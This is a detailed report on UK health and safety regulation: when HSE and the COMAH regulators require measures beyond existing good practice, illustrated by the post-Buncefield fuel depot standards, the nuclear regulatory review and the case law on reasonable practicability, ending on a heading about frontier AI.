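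The inspectors score the operator separately on present and future risk. To do well on present risk, the operator must already have taken all necessary measures. To do well on future risk in the early years, it needs an assessment and a plan to introduce each measure at an appropriate time.

The regulators tell inspectors that, before taking enforcement action, they should consider the status of the good practice, its publication date and how long a firm could reasonably need to adopt it. The regulators are stricter with new sites and major modifications, where they want good practice, and "where necessary best practice", in place before construction or operation. HSE's design guidance is similarly strict about new plant.

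Inspectors have much more to compare a site with when the hazard is familiar. For the design of offshore process plant, HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)* lists about a dozen published standards and guides. Inspectors check whether the operator has carried out suitable hazard studies and confirm that a sample of the measures it selected exists on the installation.

### Who has to prove what

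The lack of a code may make an inspector hesitate to serve a notice, but if the dispute reaches a court or tribunal, the firm has the harder task. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proving reasonable practicability on the accused, but it refers only to criminal cases. An appeal against a notice is a civil case heard by an employment tribunal.

HSE tells inspectors that the duty holder bears the burden of proof in both. It relies on *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan and Sons*, a 1968 House of Lords decision about civil claims. In *Readmans v Leeds City Council* (1992), a court said it would be "inelegant, if not absurd" to apply a different burden in an appeal against a prohibition notice.

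Sometimes the known facts call for improvement, but an inspector cannot easily say which reasonably practicable steps the firm has failed to take. HSE advises inspectors that if the duty depends on reasonable practicability, the existence of a risk should be enough to uphold a notice. This helps an inspector facing a new technology, because its operator is likely to know far more about the possible safeguards.

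HSE cites no case for this advice, and it fits awkwardly with the requirement that the notice make the remedy clear. It also differs from the withdrawn general circular, which required inspectors to be able to suggest a further measure. The two are compatible if the inspector can describe the result the firm should achieve and leaves the firm to work out how. If nobody can suggest any way to achieve it, the notice would be hard to defend.

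### Evidence that arrives after the notice

An inspector may have to act on incomplete information, and later tests may show that there was no danger. The Supreme Court decided what should happen then in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). According to Lady Black's judgment, inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea in April 2013 and concluded that corrosion had made the stairways and platforms leading to the helicopter deck unsafe. One of them served a prohibition notice on Chevron.

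Chevron appealed, and in July it had the metalwork removed and tested. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was. The tribunal said it would have upheld the notice, with changes, on the information available to the inspector in April. But it took the test results into account, found there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice.

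The inspector argued that a tribunal should consider only what he knew or could reasonably have known when he served the notice. The Court of Appeal had taken that view in *Hague v Rotary Yorkshire* (2015), reasoning that an inspector may be right to act on an apparent danger that later turns out not to exist. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal must decide what the risk really was when the notice was served. The tribunal may use any relevant evidence, including evidence that came to light later.

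Black did not think this would discourage inspectors. A firm must obey a prohibition notice until a tribunal suspends or cancels it, and cancellation is not a criticism of the inspector. She suggested that inspectors might even feel less inhibited, knowing that an appeal can correct a mistake. Inspectors have no power to withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, so only an appeal can remove it.

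The judgment concerned a prohibition notice, but the same section of the Act governs appeals against improvement notices. Gray and Gillespie (2018) consider that the judgment applies to improvement notices too. Gray was one of the barristers in the case.

If they are right, a firm that receives an improvement notice requiring a further measure can commission a cost-benefit analysis afterwards and rely on it in the appeal. The appeal suspends the notice, so the firm need not install the measure in the meantime. Chevron could test its steel against a recognised standard, but a firm with a new technology may have no accepted test. On HSE's view of the burden of proof, an inconclusive study would not be enough to show that the measure was not reasonably practicable.

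### Challenging a decision without a notice

A tribunal can help only a firm that has received a notice, and it must appeal within 21 days. A COMAH operator that objects to an action in an inspection report has a separate route, which the regulators and industry developed together. The COMAH Competent Authority describes four stages:

1. The operator discusses the decision with the local inspector or the manager responsible for inspections of the site.
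2. The inspector's line manager reviews it.
3. An operations manager from a different region considers the challenge.
4. The case goes to HSE's Independent Regulatory Challenge Panel.

Trade associations may provide supporting information, which could help an operator show how other sites deal with the same hazard.

Operators pay for most of the regulators' COMAH work by the hour, so a long dispute over a further measure can be expensive even if the operator never has to install it. The regulators stop charging for their costs of an appeal once the tribunal or panel has received it.

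### How often does this happen?

Public records show little about how often HSE enforces demands that go beyond good practice. HSE publishes its notices and prosecutions, but under the Enforcement Management Model a demand based on first principles should usually end in a letter or a verbal warning. Also, if a firm wins an appeal against a notice, that notice does not appear on the public database.

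The published notices are also hard to sort by what they rest on. A notice that cites section 2 or 3 of the 1974 Act may rest on a British Standard or on the inspector's own reasoning, so a count by legal provision would mix the two. In fatal, major and some other cases, inspectors record on a form how they applied the model, but HSE treats the form as legally privileged and does not disclose it.

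## Where has HSE asked an industry for more than its existing practice?

Fuel storage is the best documented case. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, and the vapour exploded. HSE and the environmental regulators then required other depots to install better protection than most of them had, and the new standards later became good practice. In two other cases the regulators acted before an accident. They are asking COMAH sites to plan for a changing climate, and HSE advised the operator of an early carbon dioxide storage project. Neither case has produced demands as specific as those made of fuel depots.

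### What petrol depots did before Buncefield

A depot receives fuel by pipeline, from ships or from a refinery, and has to stop the flow before a tank overflows. Before the accident, depots' systems for doing this ranged from fully automatic ones that worked independently of the tank's ordinary level gauge to simple manual ones, according to a 2008 draft standard, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks*.

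Operators had some reason to accept manual protection. *The Buncefield Investigation* (UK Government, 2008) explains that most overfills end as a pool of liquid inside the bund, the wall built around a tank to catch leaks. Few catch fire, and an explosion on the scale of Buncefield is rarer still. Rivers, who chaired the task force that industry and the regulators set up after Buncefield, recalls in *Aligned but not joined* (2025) that nobody expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause the largest explosion in Europe since the Second World War.

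The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. It affected more than 2,000 homes and 600 businesses, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025). The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) puts the cost at more than £1bn, which makes it the UK's most expensive industrial accident.

Many of the country's other depots were more than 40 years old. The COMAH Competent Authority accepted in *Containment of Bulk Hazardous Liquids at COMAH Establishments* (2008) that industry good practice would have applied to these sites all along, but told the operators to upgrade anyway. It now knew that an overflow could be far more destructive than anyone had assumed. As with welding fume, new knowledge had made an accepted level of control inadequate.

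### The first demands

The regulators acted before the accident investigation had finished. In February 2006 they told every operator of a COMAH fuel depot to review its safety, then spent three months inspecting more than 100 depots against a list of 45 points. In June they set up the joint task force, which concentrated on 50 sites similar enough to Buncefield to pose the same risk.

The initial priorities were basic. Each operator had to leave enough empty space at the top of a tank for staff to react to a developing overfill, and have enough trained people on duty to do so. The depot receiving the fuel had to be able to stop a transfer without relying on the sender.

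The task force set eight priority improvements for early 2007, and about 90% of operators made them in time. It then issued 16 more recommendations with a deadline of mid-2008, and compliance reached 75% by then. The UK Government reported that the regulators took enforcement action where progress on the first eight improvements was unsatisfactory.

The fire had destroyed much of the evidence, so the investigation was slow. Rivers says the task force could act sooner because its members knew what had to work at a depot, even if they did not yet know what had failed at Buncefield. Everyone on the task force already understood tanks, valves and gauges. A regulator can therefore ask for further measures without a full explanation of an accident, if the equipment is familiar.

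### Automatic protection against overfilling

The more expensive demands came later. In March 2007 the board investigating the accident recommended that depots fit an automatic system to stop a tank overfilling. The system had to be physically and electrically separate from the gauge, so that one fault could not disable both. The regulators turned this recommendation into the draft standard of May 2008 and added a minimum level of reliability, safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1).

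The four levels come from BS EN 61511, a standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. SIL 1 is the lowest. It requires a system to reduce the risk at least tenfold, so the system may fail no more than once in every ten times it is needed. If a tank's ordinary controls would let it overflow once in 100 years, a system that only just reached SIL 1 would reduce that to once in 1,000 years.

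The UK Government described this as a significantly higher standard of reliability than depots had before Buncefield, in the UK, elsewhere in Europe or in the United States. The demand for automatic shutdown was a smaller change, because most depots on cross-country pipelines already had it. The regulators were therefore asking nearly everyone to improve on reliability, but on automation they were asking the rest of the industry to catch up with its better sites.

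The investigators had recommended a "high integrity" system, and the COMAH Competent Authority said that a system that did not reach SIL 1 was unlikely to qualify. It said operation had to be automatic because a human mistake could defeat several safeguards at once.

Operators also had to work out whether their sites needed more than SIL 1. Most used layers of protection analysis, in which an analyst lists the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident and multiplies the chances that each will fail. HSE and its laboratory reviewed some of these studies and found fundamental errors. Some operators had underestimated how often people make mistakes. Some had counted the benefit of human checks twice, or had judged a single event against a risk target meant for all hazards combined.

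Double counting can make the estimated risk much too low. If an operator assumes that two checks are independent and each fail one time in ten, it will calculate that both fail one time in 100. If the same tired person makes both checks and misses the same thing twice, the true figure could be close to one in ten.

The regulators warned that they might not accept such studies as proof that the risk was ALARP. A fixed minimum limits the harm these errors can do, because an operator cannot use an overly optimistic calculation to justify a system below SIL 1.

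### The problem of pressure surges

Automatic shutdown created a new risk at some sites. If a valve suddenly closes on a line from a ship or a refinery, pressure can surge back along the pipe and cause a different accident. The regulators therefore had to weigh this risk, as HSE expects duty holders to do.

The draft standard would have given existing sites with this problem three years to fit automatic systems, starting when somebody found a practical solution. The final version, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), came from the Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together regulators, trade associations and trade unions. It kept automatic protection to SIL 1 as the benchmark but allowed an existing site to use other measures, with no fixed end date, if automatic shutdown would cause more serious risks elsewhere.

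The operator then had to show that its alternative controlled the risk equally well. The alternative still had to include a system that met SIL 1. If it relied on a person to close a valve, the operator had to show that this person would be available and reliable.

According to Environmental Expert's *Improvements to UK safety and environmental standards post-Buncefield*, regulators considered one site's timetable for installing new shut-off valves unacceptably long. The site met their demand by instead changing how it filled its tanks, so that an overfill could not lead to an accident like Buncefield.

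### Bunds and drains

The regulators also wanted better containment in case a tank did overflow. At Buncefield, fuel, firefighting foam and contaminated water had escaped from the site and polluted the groundwater. The COMAH Competent Authority consulted for three months in 2007 on its containment policy and published it in February 2008.

Under the policy, a bund must be impermeable, and no pipe may pass through its floor. It must normally hold at least 110% of its largest tank's capacity or 25% of its tanks' total capacity, whichever is greater. For example, a bund around five tanks of 10,000 cubic metres each must hold 12,500 cubic metres, because 25% of the total is more than 110% of one tank. If the fuel is flammable, the bund's joints must resist fire. Operators also need a further barrier, such as drains that lead to a sump, for anything that escapes from the bund.

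The regulators said the policy largely confirmed and summarised current good practice. Much of it was therefore new only to older sites, which had to move towards a standard that a new depot would have met anyway. This follows HSE's general rule for existing plant.

New sites had to comply with both sets of standards at once, and so did existing sites that made significant changes. The rebuilt part of Buncefield had to meet BS EN 61511 in full before it could store petrol again. Other existing sites had longer:

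| Measure | Timetable for existing sites |
|---|---|
| Overfill protection to SIL 1 | By the end of 2011 under the draft standard, with an exception for pressure surges |
| Better bunds and drains | In stages, over as much as 10 to 20 years in some cases |
| Assessment against the 2009 standards | Within six months of publication |
| Improvement plan agreed with the regulators | Within nine months of publication |

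The regulators justified the long timetable for containment by citing the disruption to depots and the need to keep the country supplied with fuel. The Environment Agency asked the higher-risk sites in England and Wales for improvement plans within six months, and by November 2008 it had received 70% of them. Lower-risk sites had 9 or 15 months.

### What the public record says about cost

The regulators acknowledged that the upgrades might be expensive, but neither the containment policy nor the draft overfill standard includes a cost estimate, so a reader cannot tell from either document how the cost compared with the harm the measures would prevent.

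The accident cost £1bn, which suggests that depots could justify spending a good deal to prevent another, but how much depends on how often such an explosion would otherwise happen. If better protection at the 50 similar sites prevented one such accident every 100 years, it would save an average of £10m a year, or £200,000 a year per site. If it prevented one every 1,000 years, the saving would be £20,000 a year per site. These frequencies are only illustrations, but they show why the regulators' conclusion is hard to check without their estimates.

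Even after a very costly accident, the regulators checked whether some of the investigators' recommendations would work before asking the industry to adopt them. The investigators wanted operators to detect flammable vapour in bunds, for example by installing gas detectors. The regulators commissioned research, which indicated that detectors might not be reliable enough to trigger an emergency shutdown, so they began looking for other ways to find leaks. The design of a tank's top can affect how much vapour an overflow produces, but the regulators delayed guidance on redesigning it because a new design might make other parts of the tank less safe.

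### The legal footing

The regulators imposed these standards without a new law from Parliament. They relied on the duty to take "all measures necessary" in the 1999 COMAH regulations, which were then in force. Their new documents described what they thought this duty required at a fuel depot.

The Process Safety Leadership Group called its standards a minimum and expected existing petrol depots to meet them in full. But it said that its guidance was not an authoritative interpretation of the law and that operators could comply in other ways. It accepted that full compliance might not be reasonably practicable at some existing sites, where the operator and the regulators would have to agree on how fully to comply. An operator could therefore still argue that an upgrade was grossly disproportionate, although its own trade association had helped to write the standard.

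The full standards applied only to upright, above-ground petrol tanks that had walls more than 5 metres high and were filled at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Some other liquids could form a large vapour cloud, but in 2009 the group had not decided how far the standards should apply to them. In the meantime, operators that stored those liquids had to take account of the guidance when meeting their ordinary duties.

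The investigators asked the regulators to set formal written standards for what bunds must achieve, so that the regulators could insist on them if the industry made too little progress. HSE's enforcement model follows the same logic.

### How the new standards became good practice

Industry accepted the main demand fairly quickly. Process Engineering's *Buncefield* reports that the companies in two trade associations, for petroleum and tank storage, agreed to install overfill protection to at least SIL 1. By November 2008, just over 80% of sites either had this protection or had a plan to install it, but the figure does not show how many already had it.

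Rivers attributes the progress to a change in how regulators and industry worked. Before Buncefield, one side would propose a change and the other would answer with a counter-proposal. Afterwards they wrote the standards together, while the regulators kept the power to act alone. Rivers helped to lead this work and now sits on HSE's board, so he is not a neutral judge, but the deadlines and compliance figures support his view that it produced results.

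By 2016 the regulators treated these standards as good practice. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016) lists both the containment policy and the 2009 report as examples. The regulators also told inspectors that the 2009 report might be relevant good practice in other sectors that had no guidance of their own on bund design, so measures they had first demanded from about 50 petrol depots could now be the starting point for a site in another industry.

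A depot that met all the post-Buncefield standards might still have to look for further measures if its remaining risk was not broadly acceptable. An operator that showed it could not reasonably upgrade to the new standard had to consider other ways to reduce the risk.

The evidence that these measures prevented accidents is encouraging but limited. The Environment Agency says that the operators at Buncefield have implemented the standards, and that no COMAH site has had an accident with serious environmental effects beyond its boundary in the past 13 years, a period that began soon after the 2011 target for overfill protection. But serious accidents are rare anyway, and the figure covers every type of COMAH site and excludes harm to people. Neither the Environment Agency nor HSE gave a final compliance rate for fuel depots in its account of the 20th anniversary.

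A standard can also become good practice without every operator following it. Rivers says that one of the main challenges for the forum that has brought industry and the regulators together since 2013 is making "good practice into common practice". The forum is still trying to reach operators that do not take part.

### Climate change

Current natural hazard inspections require many COMAH operators to assess future risk for the first time. Operators already had to consider natural causes of accidents, and inspectors had a guide to flood preparedness. But many operators still rely on engineering codes that contain historical climate data.

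The COMAH Competent Authority does not consider it enough for a site to meet its original design code. The risk may already have risen since the operator designed the site, and some accidents operators could once reasonably dismiss as too unlikely may become credible. For example, an operator might have sized its drains for the heaviest rainfall on record in the 1970s. Those drains could still meet the code but let a bund flood in a storm that is no longer exceptional.

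An operator must therefore check whether the codes it uses take account of climate change. If a code does not, the operator must show that it has considered the implications itself and has planned or introduced suitable measures. Inspectors may also ask how it has compensated for equipment that could now be operating outside its design conditions. These demands clearly go beyond the existing code, although inspectors leave the operator to work out the measures.

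Much of the work concerns timing. The operator must estimate how quickly a risk is growing and how long a measure would take to install, so that it knows when it must decide. For example, a coastal site might plan to raise its flood wall once the sea reaches a certain level, and begin the design work several years before it expects that to happen. The plan may include changes that the site will not need for many years, and the operator must revise it if the climate changes faster or more slowly than assumed.

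The regulators make an exception for sites that will close within five years, which need to control only present-day risks. An operator could exploit this by repeatedly postponing the closure, so inspectors may ask it to verify the closing date. If an accident happens after that date, the regulators will treat the broken commitment as an aggravating factor when they decide on enforcement.

The legal basis is again the existing duty to take all measures necessary, together with COMAH's requirements on accident scenarios and management systems. The regulators acknowledge that operators may need help understanding that the duty covers risks that are still developing. They have begun with a questionnaire and an approach they describe as "informing and enabling", but their scoring system allows for letters, notices and prosecution where performance is poor.

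This is less clearly an HSE demand than the Buncefield standards were, because the environmental regulators lead the early inspections and consult HSE on specific concerns about people's safety. Also, the documented demand is for an assessment and a plan, whereas petrol depots had to install a particular kind of equipment.

In the first version of the guide, the annexes on flooding, drought, lightning, storms, cold, heat and wildfire contain headings and placeholder text, with a promise of further guidance. An inspector can use the guide to check that an operator has a sensible process, but not to find out how high a flood wall should be. The guide also does not estimate what adaptation will cost. The regulators plan to share a summary of their findings when the programme ends, so there is no result yet to compare with Buncefield.

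### Carbon dioxide storage

The COMAH lists of dangerous substances do not include carbon dioxide, even though a large release can suffocate people. Storing it in bulk therefore does not by itself place an operator under the duty to take all measures necessary or require it to write a COMAH safety report. The general duties in the 1974 Act still apply.

In Britain's first carbon dioxide injection test, HSE handled this gap through advice and inspection. It acted before any accident, but its account does not record a demand for a particular measure. There is no published cost or compliance rate to compare with those for fuel storage, and the case does not yet show how a measure for carbon dioxide becomes good practice.

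### Before or after an accident?

The most specific demands have come after people were hurt or after new evidence of harm. The fuel storage standards followed an explosion, the revised code for tower cranes followed several deaths, and HSE tightened its expectations for welding after new evidence about cancer. The regulators have acted earlier on climate change and carbon dioxide, but there they have mostly asked operators to assess the risk and propose their own measures.

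These are too few cases to establish a rule, and the public record probably exaggerates the importance of accidents. A major accident leads to an investigation, a government response and published standards, whereas if an inspector persuades a single site to add a safeguard while assessing its safety report, the only record may be a letter. General policy statements do not fill this gap. After Buncefield, for example, the regulators said they expected the highest standards where the risks were greatest, but that does not show what a particular site had to install.

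How quickly a further measure becomes the minimum depends mainly on whether the site already exists. New depots had to meet the containment policy as soon as the regulators published it, a little over two years after the explosion. For existing depots, the joint standards took about four years to write, and the target date for installing overfill protection was six years after the explosion. The slowest containment work was allowed 20 years, from 2008 to 2028.

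Even this happened under favourable conditions. The regulators were dealing with about 50 similar sites, and BS EN 61511 had provided a way to specify and test the equipment since 2004. They only had to decide that petrol depots should use the standard, and at what level. The industry guidance on climate change dates from January 2024, and the regulators have not yet written their own technical annexes, so operators are likely to wait longer for an equally precise minimum.

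## Is the expectation legally secure, and does it lead to excessive demands?

The regulators raised the standard for petrol depots without a new Act of Parliament or a court ruling. Some critics complain that this kind of power leaves firms unable to know in advance what will satisfy an inspector, so they pay for safeguards that achieve very little. Others complain of the opposite, that inspectors seldom go beyond published codes and leave the difficult calculations to the firms.

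### The charge of excess

The most detailed case for the first complaint comes from the nuclear industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate body, took over nuclear safety regulation from HSE in 2014 and applies the same legal test. In *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), ONR identifies ALARP as the requirement of the 1974 Act, and ONR (2017) links its decisions on risk to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

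In 2025 the government asked a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to propose reforms. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) called the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributed much of the high cost to over-cautious regulation.

Fingleton accepts that good practice works well for firms with lower hazards, because it spares them a detailed safety case. Nuclear firms, however, often treat ONR's guidance to its inspectors as a list of requirements. Following it looks like the easiest route to approval, and many firms lack the experts to argue for anything else. The mistake is understandable, since ONR's guide to ALARP tells inspectors that its safety assessment principles represent relevant good practice. The design of each new plant can then become the standard for the next, so demands rise even when the risk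 has not, a process he calls "ratcheting".

Both of his main examples involve the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted to the regulators for design review. The reactor's spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is normal for this type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm limit on lifts at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long, and some would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense.

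The second example is a set of costly air filters that Hitachi-GE added during the same review. Fingleton puts the reduction in emissions at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, which is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, a rough calculation shows how little the filters achieved:

- The dose to each person falls by 0.0001 mSv a year.
- The standard model of radiation risk assumes that each mSv adds 0.005% to a person's chance of dying of cancer, so the filters remove a chance of 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure.
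- If 1,000 people got this benefit for 60 years, the filters would avert 0.0003 deaths, worth about £700 at HSE's current value.

Even a proportion factor of 10 would justify spending only about £7,000, so on these assumptions the ALARP test did not require the filters. Fingleton says firms make such decisions because they expect an extra safeguard to cost less than persuading the regulator that it is unnecessary. Some newcomers also fear that arguing will damage their reputation with the regulator. He adds that regulators too often say "not good enough" without describing what would be.

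Fingleton also criticises ONR's numerical targets. Dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year by the standard model's 5% risk per sievert gives 0.02 mSv a year, which ONR uses as its target for people outside a site. The average person in the UK receives 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08 mSv. ONR intends the target to tell inspectors when further questions would waste their time, but Fingleton found firms and regulators treat it as a goal. A 2006 update lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

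### What the government adopted

Three of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations concern the ALARP test and good practice directly. The government accepted all 47 in principle, but Minhinick, in *Building our nuclear nation*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, points out that it will not carry out some of them as proposed. The government's own document of the same name, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), gives these plans:

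| Recommendation | Government's plan in March 2026 | Effect on HSE |
|---|---|---|
| **6.** Define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, and direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to | An expert panel would define the terms for the sector and consider the direction | None; the panel may not change HSE's framework or its numerical boundaries |
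| **7.** Revise nuclear regulators' guidance, and leave duty holders to identify good practice | ONR would publish revised guidance in December 2026 | None directly |
| **8.** Make regulations under the 1974 Act that replace gross disproportion with proportionality, and update *Reducing risks, protecting people* to match | Define "grossly disproportionate" in regulations, to help employers in the nuclear industry | None planned outside the nuclear industry |

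Recommendation 8 could have changed HSE's work the most, and the Taskforce named HSE as one of the bodies responsible for it. The recommended test would have covered the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the number of people at risk, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, thought the recommendation had important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. The Taskforce had received a proposal for a virtually identical test from Nail's firm, Burges Salmon.

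The government's version is narrower, since it would define the existing phrase for one industry. The government also promised that the change would not reduce the protection of workers or the public, which limits what the definition can do. If the definition let a nuclear firm refuse any measure whose cost exceeded its benefit, the firm could leave out safeguards that the present test requires.

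The government planned to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year. Progress on the wider programme has been slow. A Centre for British Progress assessment, reported in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026), found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late. ONR has made more progress on its guidance. It consulted on revised safety assessment principles from 27 July to 18 September (Nuclear Industry Association, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, 2026). In September it also published a policy on relevant good practice, stressing that this is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

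Government, regulators and industry had already agreed some principles for applying ALARP to nuclear sites. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which came out two days after the Taskforce's report, is largely about when "enough evidence is enough". Firms and regulators should agree early on which good practice is relevant, keep to earlier decisions unless circumstances change, and avoid adding one cautious assumption to another. If a risk would be hard to distinguish from those of everyday life, that should count in favour of stopping. A firm that disagrees with an inspector should be able to get a second opinion.

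The principles impose no new requirements, and the government warns against assuming that they apply to other sectors. They also leave the expectation of further measures in place. Good practice may be enough for a familiar problem, but in novel or high-risk situations it is only a starting point for more detailed work. The government therefore accepted that nuclear regulation had become excessive, but did not reject the idea that some hazards need more than good practice.

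### How strong is the charge?

ALARP, properly applied, would have prevented the problems in both of Fingleton's examples. HSE tells its staff that standards need not rise continually, and ONR did accept the original fuel pool. This suggests the fault was in how people applied the test. That is little help to a firm that wins the argument after years of delay, but it is a reason to correct the practice before changing the law. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, for instance, saved about £94m and nine months under the existing law by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

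The Taskforce's evidence is also hard to check. To let people speak openly, the Taskforce did not cite the consultation responses or the material behind its case studies. It did not give a cost for the fuel pool dispute or the filters, or estimate how often such disputes occur. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the government's whole nuclear deregulation programme is based on assumption and plays down safety risks.

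Some of the burden will remain whatever the government does. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* welcomes simpler safety cases, but says they will inevitably have to stay detailed and technical enough to satisfy ONR.

The charge of excessive demands applies less directly to HSE. A nuclear developer needs ONR's consent at several stages, and each month of waiting is expensive, so it has a strong reason to give in to ONR's demands. Most employers that HSE regulates don't need permission to operate. Offshore operators and major chemical sites are closer to the nuclear case, because they must submit safety documents and pay for much of the regulator's time. They could well buy an unnecessary safeguard to end a dispute with the regulator, but the Taskforce did not study them.

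### The charge of weakness

The opposite complaint is that an inspector with limited time has good reason to concentrate on breaches of codes, even at a site where the greatest danger is not covered by any code. HSE says that "probably the majority" of its judgements compare what a firm does with relevant good practice, and its enforcement model supports a stronger response where a published standard exists.

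The firm chooses the accident scenarios, estimates their likelihood and prices the safeguards, and it benefits if the estimated risk is low. The errors HSE found in operators' studies after Buncefield, such as counting one human check twice, made sites look safer than they were.

Fingleton's findings also support this complaint, although he used them to argue for less regulation. He reports that a large majority of the nuclear industry's ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments and make little use of cost-benefit analysis. A firm that hasn't compared a measure's cost with its benefit may have spent too much, but it may equally have rejected a measure it should have adopted. The government wants to stop consultancies writing safety cases "to tick boxes for regulators". Such a safety case can follow all the guidance even if the firm doesn't understand its own plant.

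HSE has a reasonable answer to part of this. Comparing a site with a good code is quick and consistent. The firm also knows its plant better than an inspector does, so it makes sense for the firm to do the calculation and for the inspector to challenge it. In court, the firm would have to prove its case. Regulators can also set a fixed minimum, as they did for overfill protection.

That answer is weakest for a danger that neither the industry nor the regulator has recognised, such as the one at petrol depots before Buncefield. For recognised dangers, it depends on inspectors having the time and expertise to examine a firm's calculations.

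Both complaints could be right about different sites, since a firm that must wait for permission may do too much and one that inspectors seldom visit may do too little. Fingleton recommends more cost-benefit analysis to reduce excess, but it would also make it easier to see when a firm has done too little, provided somebody independent checks the figures.

### Does following a recognised standard protect an employer?

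If a code gave complete legal protection, HSE could not expect anything beyond it. The main modern authority on whether it does is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). Textile factory workers claimed compensation for partial hearing loss after working in noise that was mostly between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels but acknowledged that this would not remove all the risk.

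The workers sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal found for them on the statutory claim, reasoning that a workplace that damages people's hearing is not safe, whatever people thought at the time. The Supreme Court disagreed by three to two. The majority held that safety had to be judged by the standards of the period, and that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Cetnik and Keen note in *Back to the future?* (2011) that the decision largely restored the trial judge's 2007 ruling.

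This protects an employer that follows clear official guidance on the specific risk that later causes harm. It poses a problem for the stricter reading of HSE's policy, which requires a firm to keep looking for further measures if the remaining risk is large enough, even when a code covers the whole hazard. The textile firms knew that some risk remained below 90 decibels, but most of them did not have to act on it.

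The protection has limits. The trial judge held that two larger companies understood the danger better than most and should have acted by 1985. A firm with specialist knowledge may therefore have to do more than the code requires. The code also dealt directly with noise at work, so a firm whose code covers only part of its hazard cannot rely on the case. Finally, a criminal court applying the 1974 Act to a major hazard could find that the decision does not apply, because the claims were for compensation under an older Act and the law of negligence.

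### Must the disproportion be gross?

Lord Mance, one of the majority, also questioned the "gross disproportion" test on which HSE's approach depends, calling it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that simply required the employer to do all that was reasonably practicable. Nail attributes the remark to the court, but Lord Mance introduced it as his own view. The majority had decided the statutory claim mainly on the meaning of "safe", so there is a good argument that the remark was unnecessary to the result and does not bind other courts. Fingleton says lawyers disagree about this, and he considers the case law inconsistent because some early judgments asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate.

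HSE still follows *Edwards* and insists that the disproportion "must always be gross". If a court preferred Lord Mance's view, a firm could reject more of the measures on its list. For example, the £4m containment system at the chemical works, with its factor of about 4, would be much easier to refuse. The firm would still have to list and weigh the measures, because otherwise it could not show that it had done what was reasonably practicable.

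HSE has weaker legal support for its view that the permitted disproportion grows with the risk. It introduces this view with "we believe" because no authoritative case law settles the question. It relies on Lord Justice Tucker's statement in *Edwards* that cost carries less weight as the risk increases, but that could be true even if the proportion factor were constant. If the factor is always 2, a firm must spend up to £2m to prevent £1m of harm and up to £20m to prevent £10m of harm. If HSE raises the factor to 10 for the second case, the firm must spend up to £100m, and the additional £80m depends on HSE's interpretation.

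HSE's other reason for using a higher factor is that it gives some protection against mistakes in estimating costs and benefits. These estimates are imprecise, and a mistake about a large risk can kill more people than a mistake about a small one. This policy is sensible, but a court might prefer to deal with the uncertainty by requiring better evidence.

The courts have also given no guidance on whether a firm must take account of societal concerns. HSE believes that every judgement about gross disproportion should reflect societal risk. But it expects firms to give extra weight to other concerns only where regulations, an approved code or HSE guidance require it. These concerns include dread of long-term or irreversible effects and the loss of public trust after an accident.

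A court could accept that a firm must count every death and still refuse to give 100 deaths in one accident more weight than 100 separate deaths. The COMAH regulations require operators to prevent major accidents but do not settle whether deaths in a single accident should carry more weight.

HSE's approach therefore has foundations of different strength:

| Part of the approach | Main basis |
|---|---|
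| A duty holder must weigh the risk against the sacrifice | Case law: *Edwards* |
| It may omit a measure only if the disproportion is gross | Case law: *Edwards*, though Lord Mance doubted it |
| It may rely on a clear official standard for the risk in question, unless it knows better | Case law: *Baker*, in civil claims |
| Good practice is the minimum, and may not be enough for high, complex or novel hazards | HSE policy, applying the general duties in the 1974 Act |
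| The permitted disproportion grows with the risk | HSE policy |
| Accidents that kill many people deserve extra weight | HSE policy |
| Proportion factors and numerical risk limits | HSE policy |
| Cautious assumptions should replace missing evidence | HSE policy, in line with wider government policy |

The duty to look for further measures is more legally secure than its place in the table suggests. A firm that only follows a code that does not cover its hazard is in much the same position as the National Coal Board in *Edwards*. How much the firm must then spend is far less certain, and a court could require less than HSE would.

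## Does frontier AI count as a novel hazard in HSE's sense?

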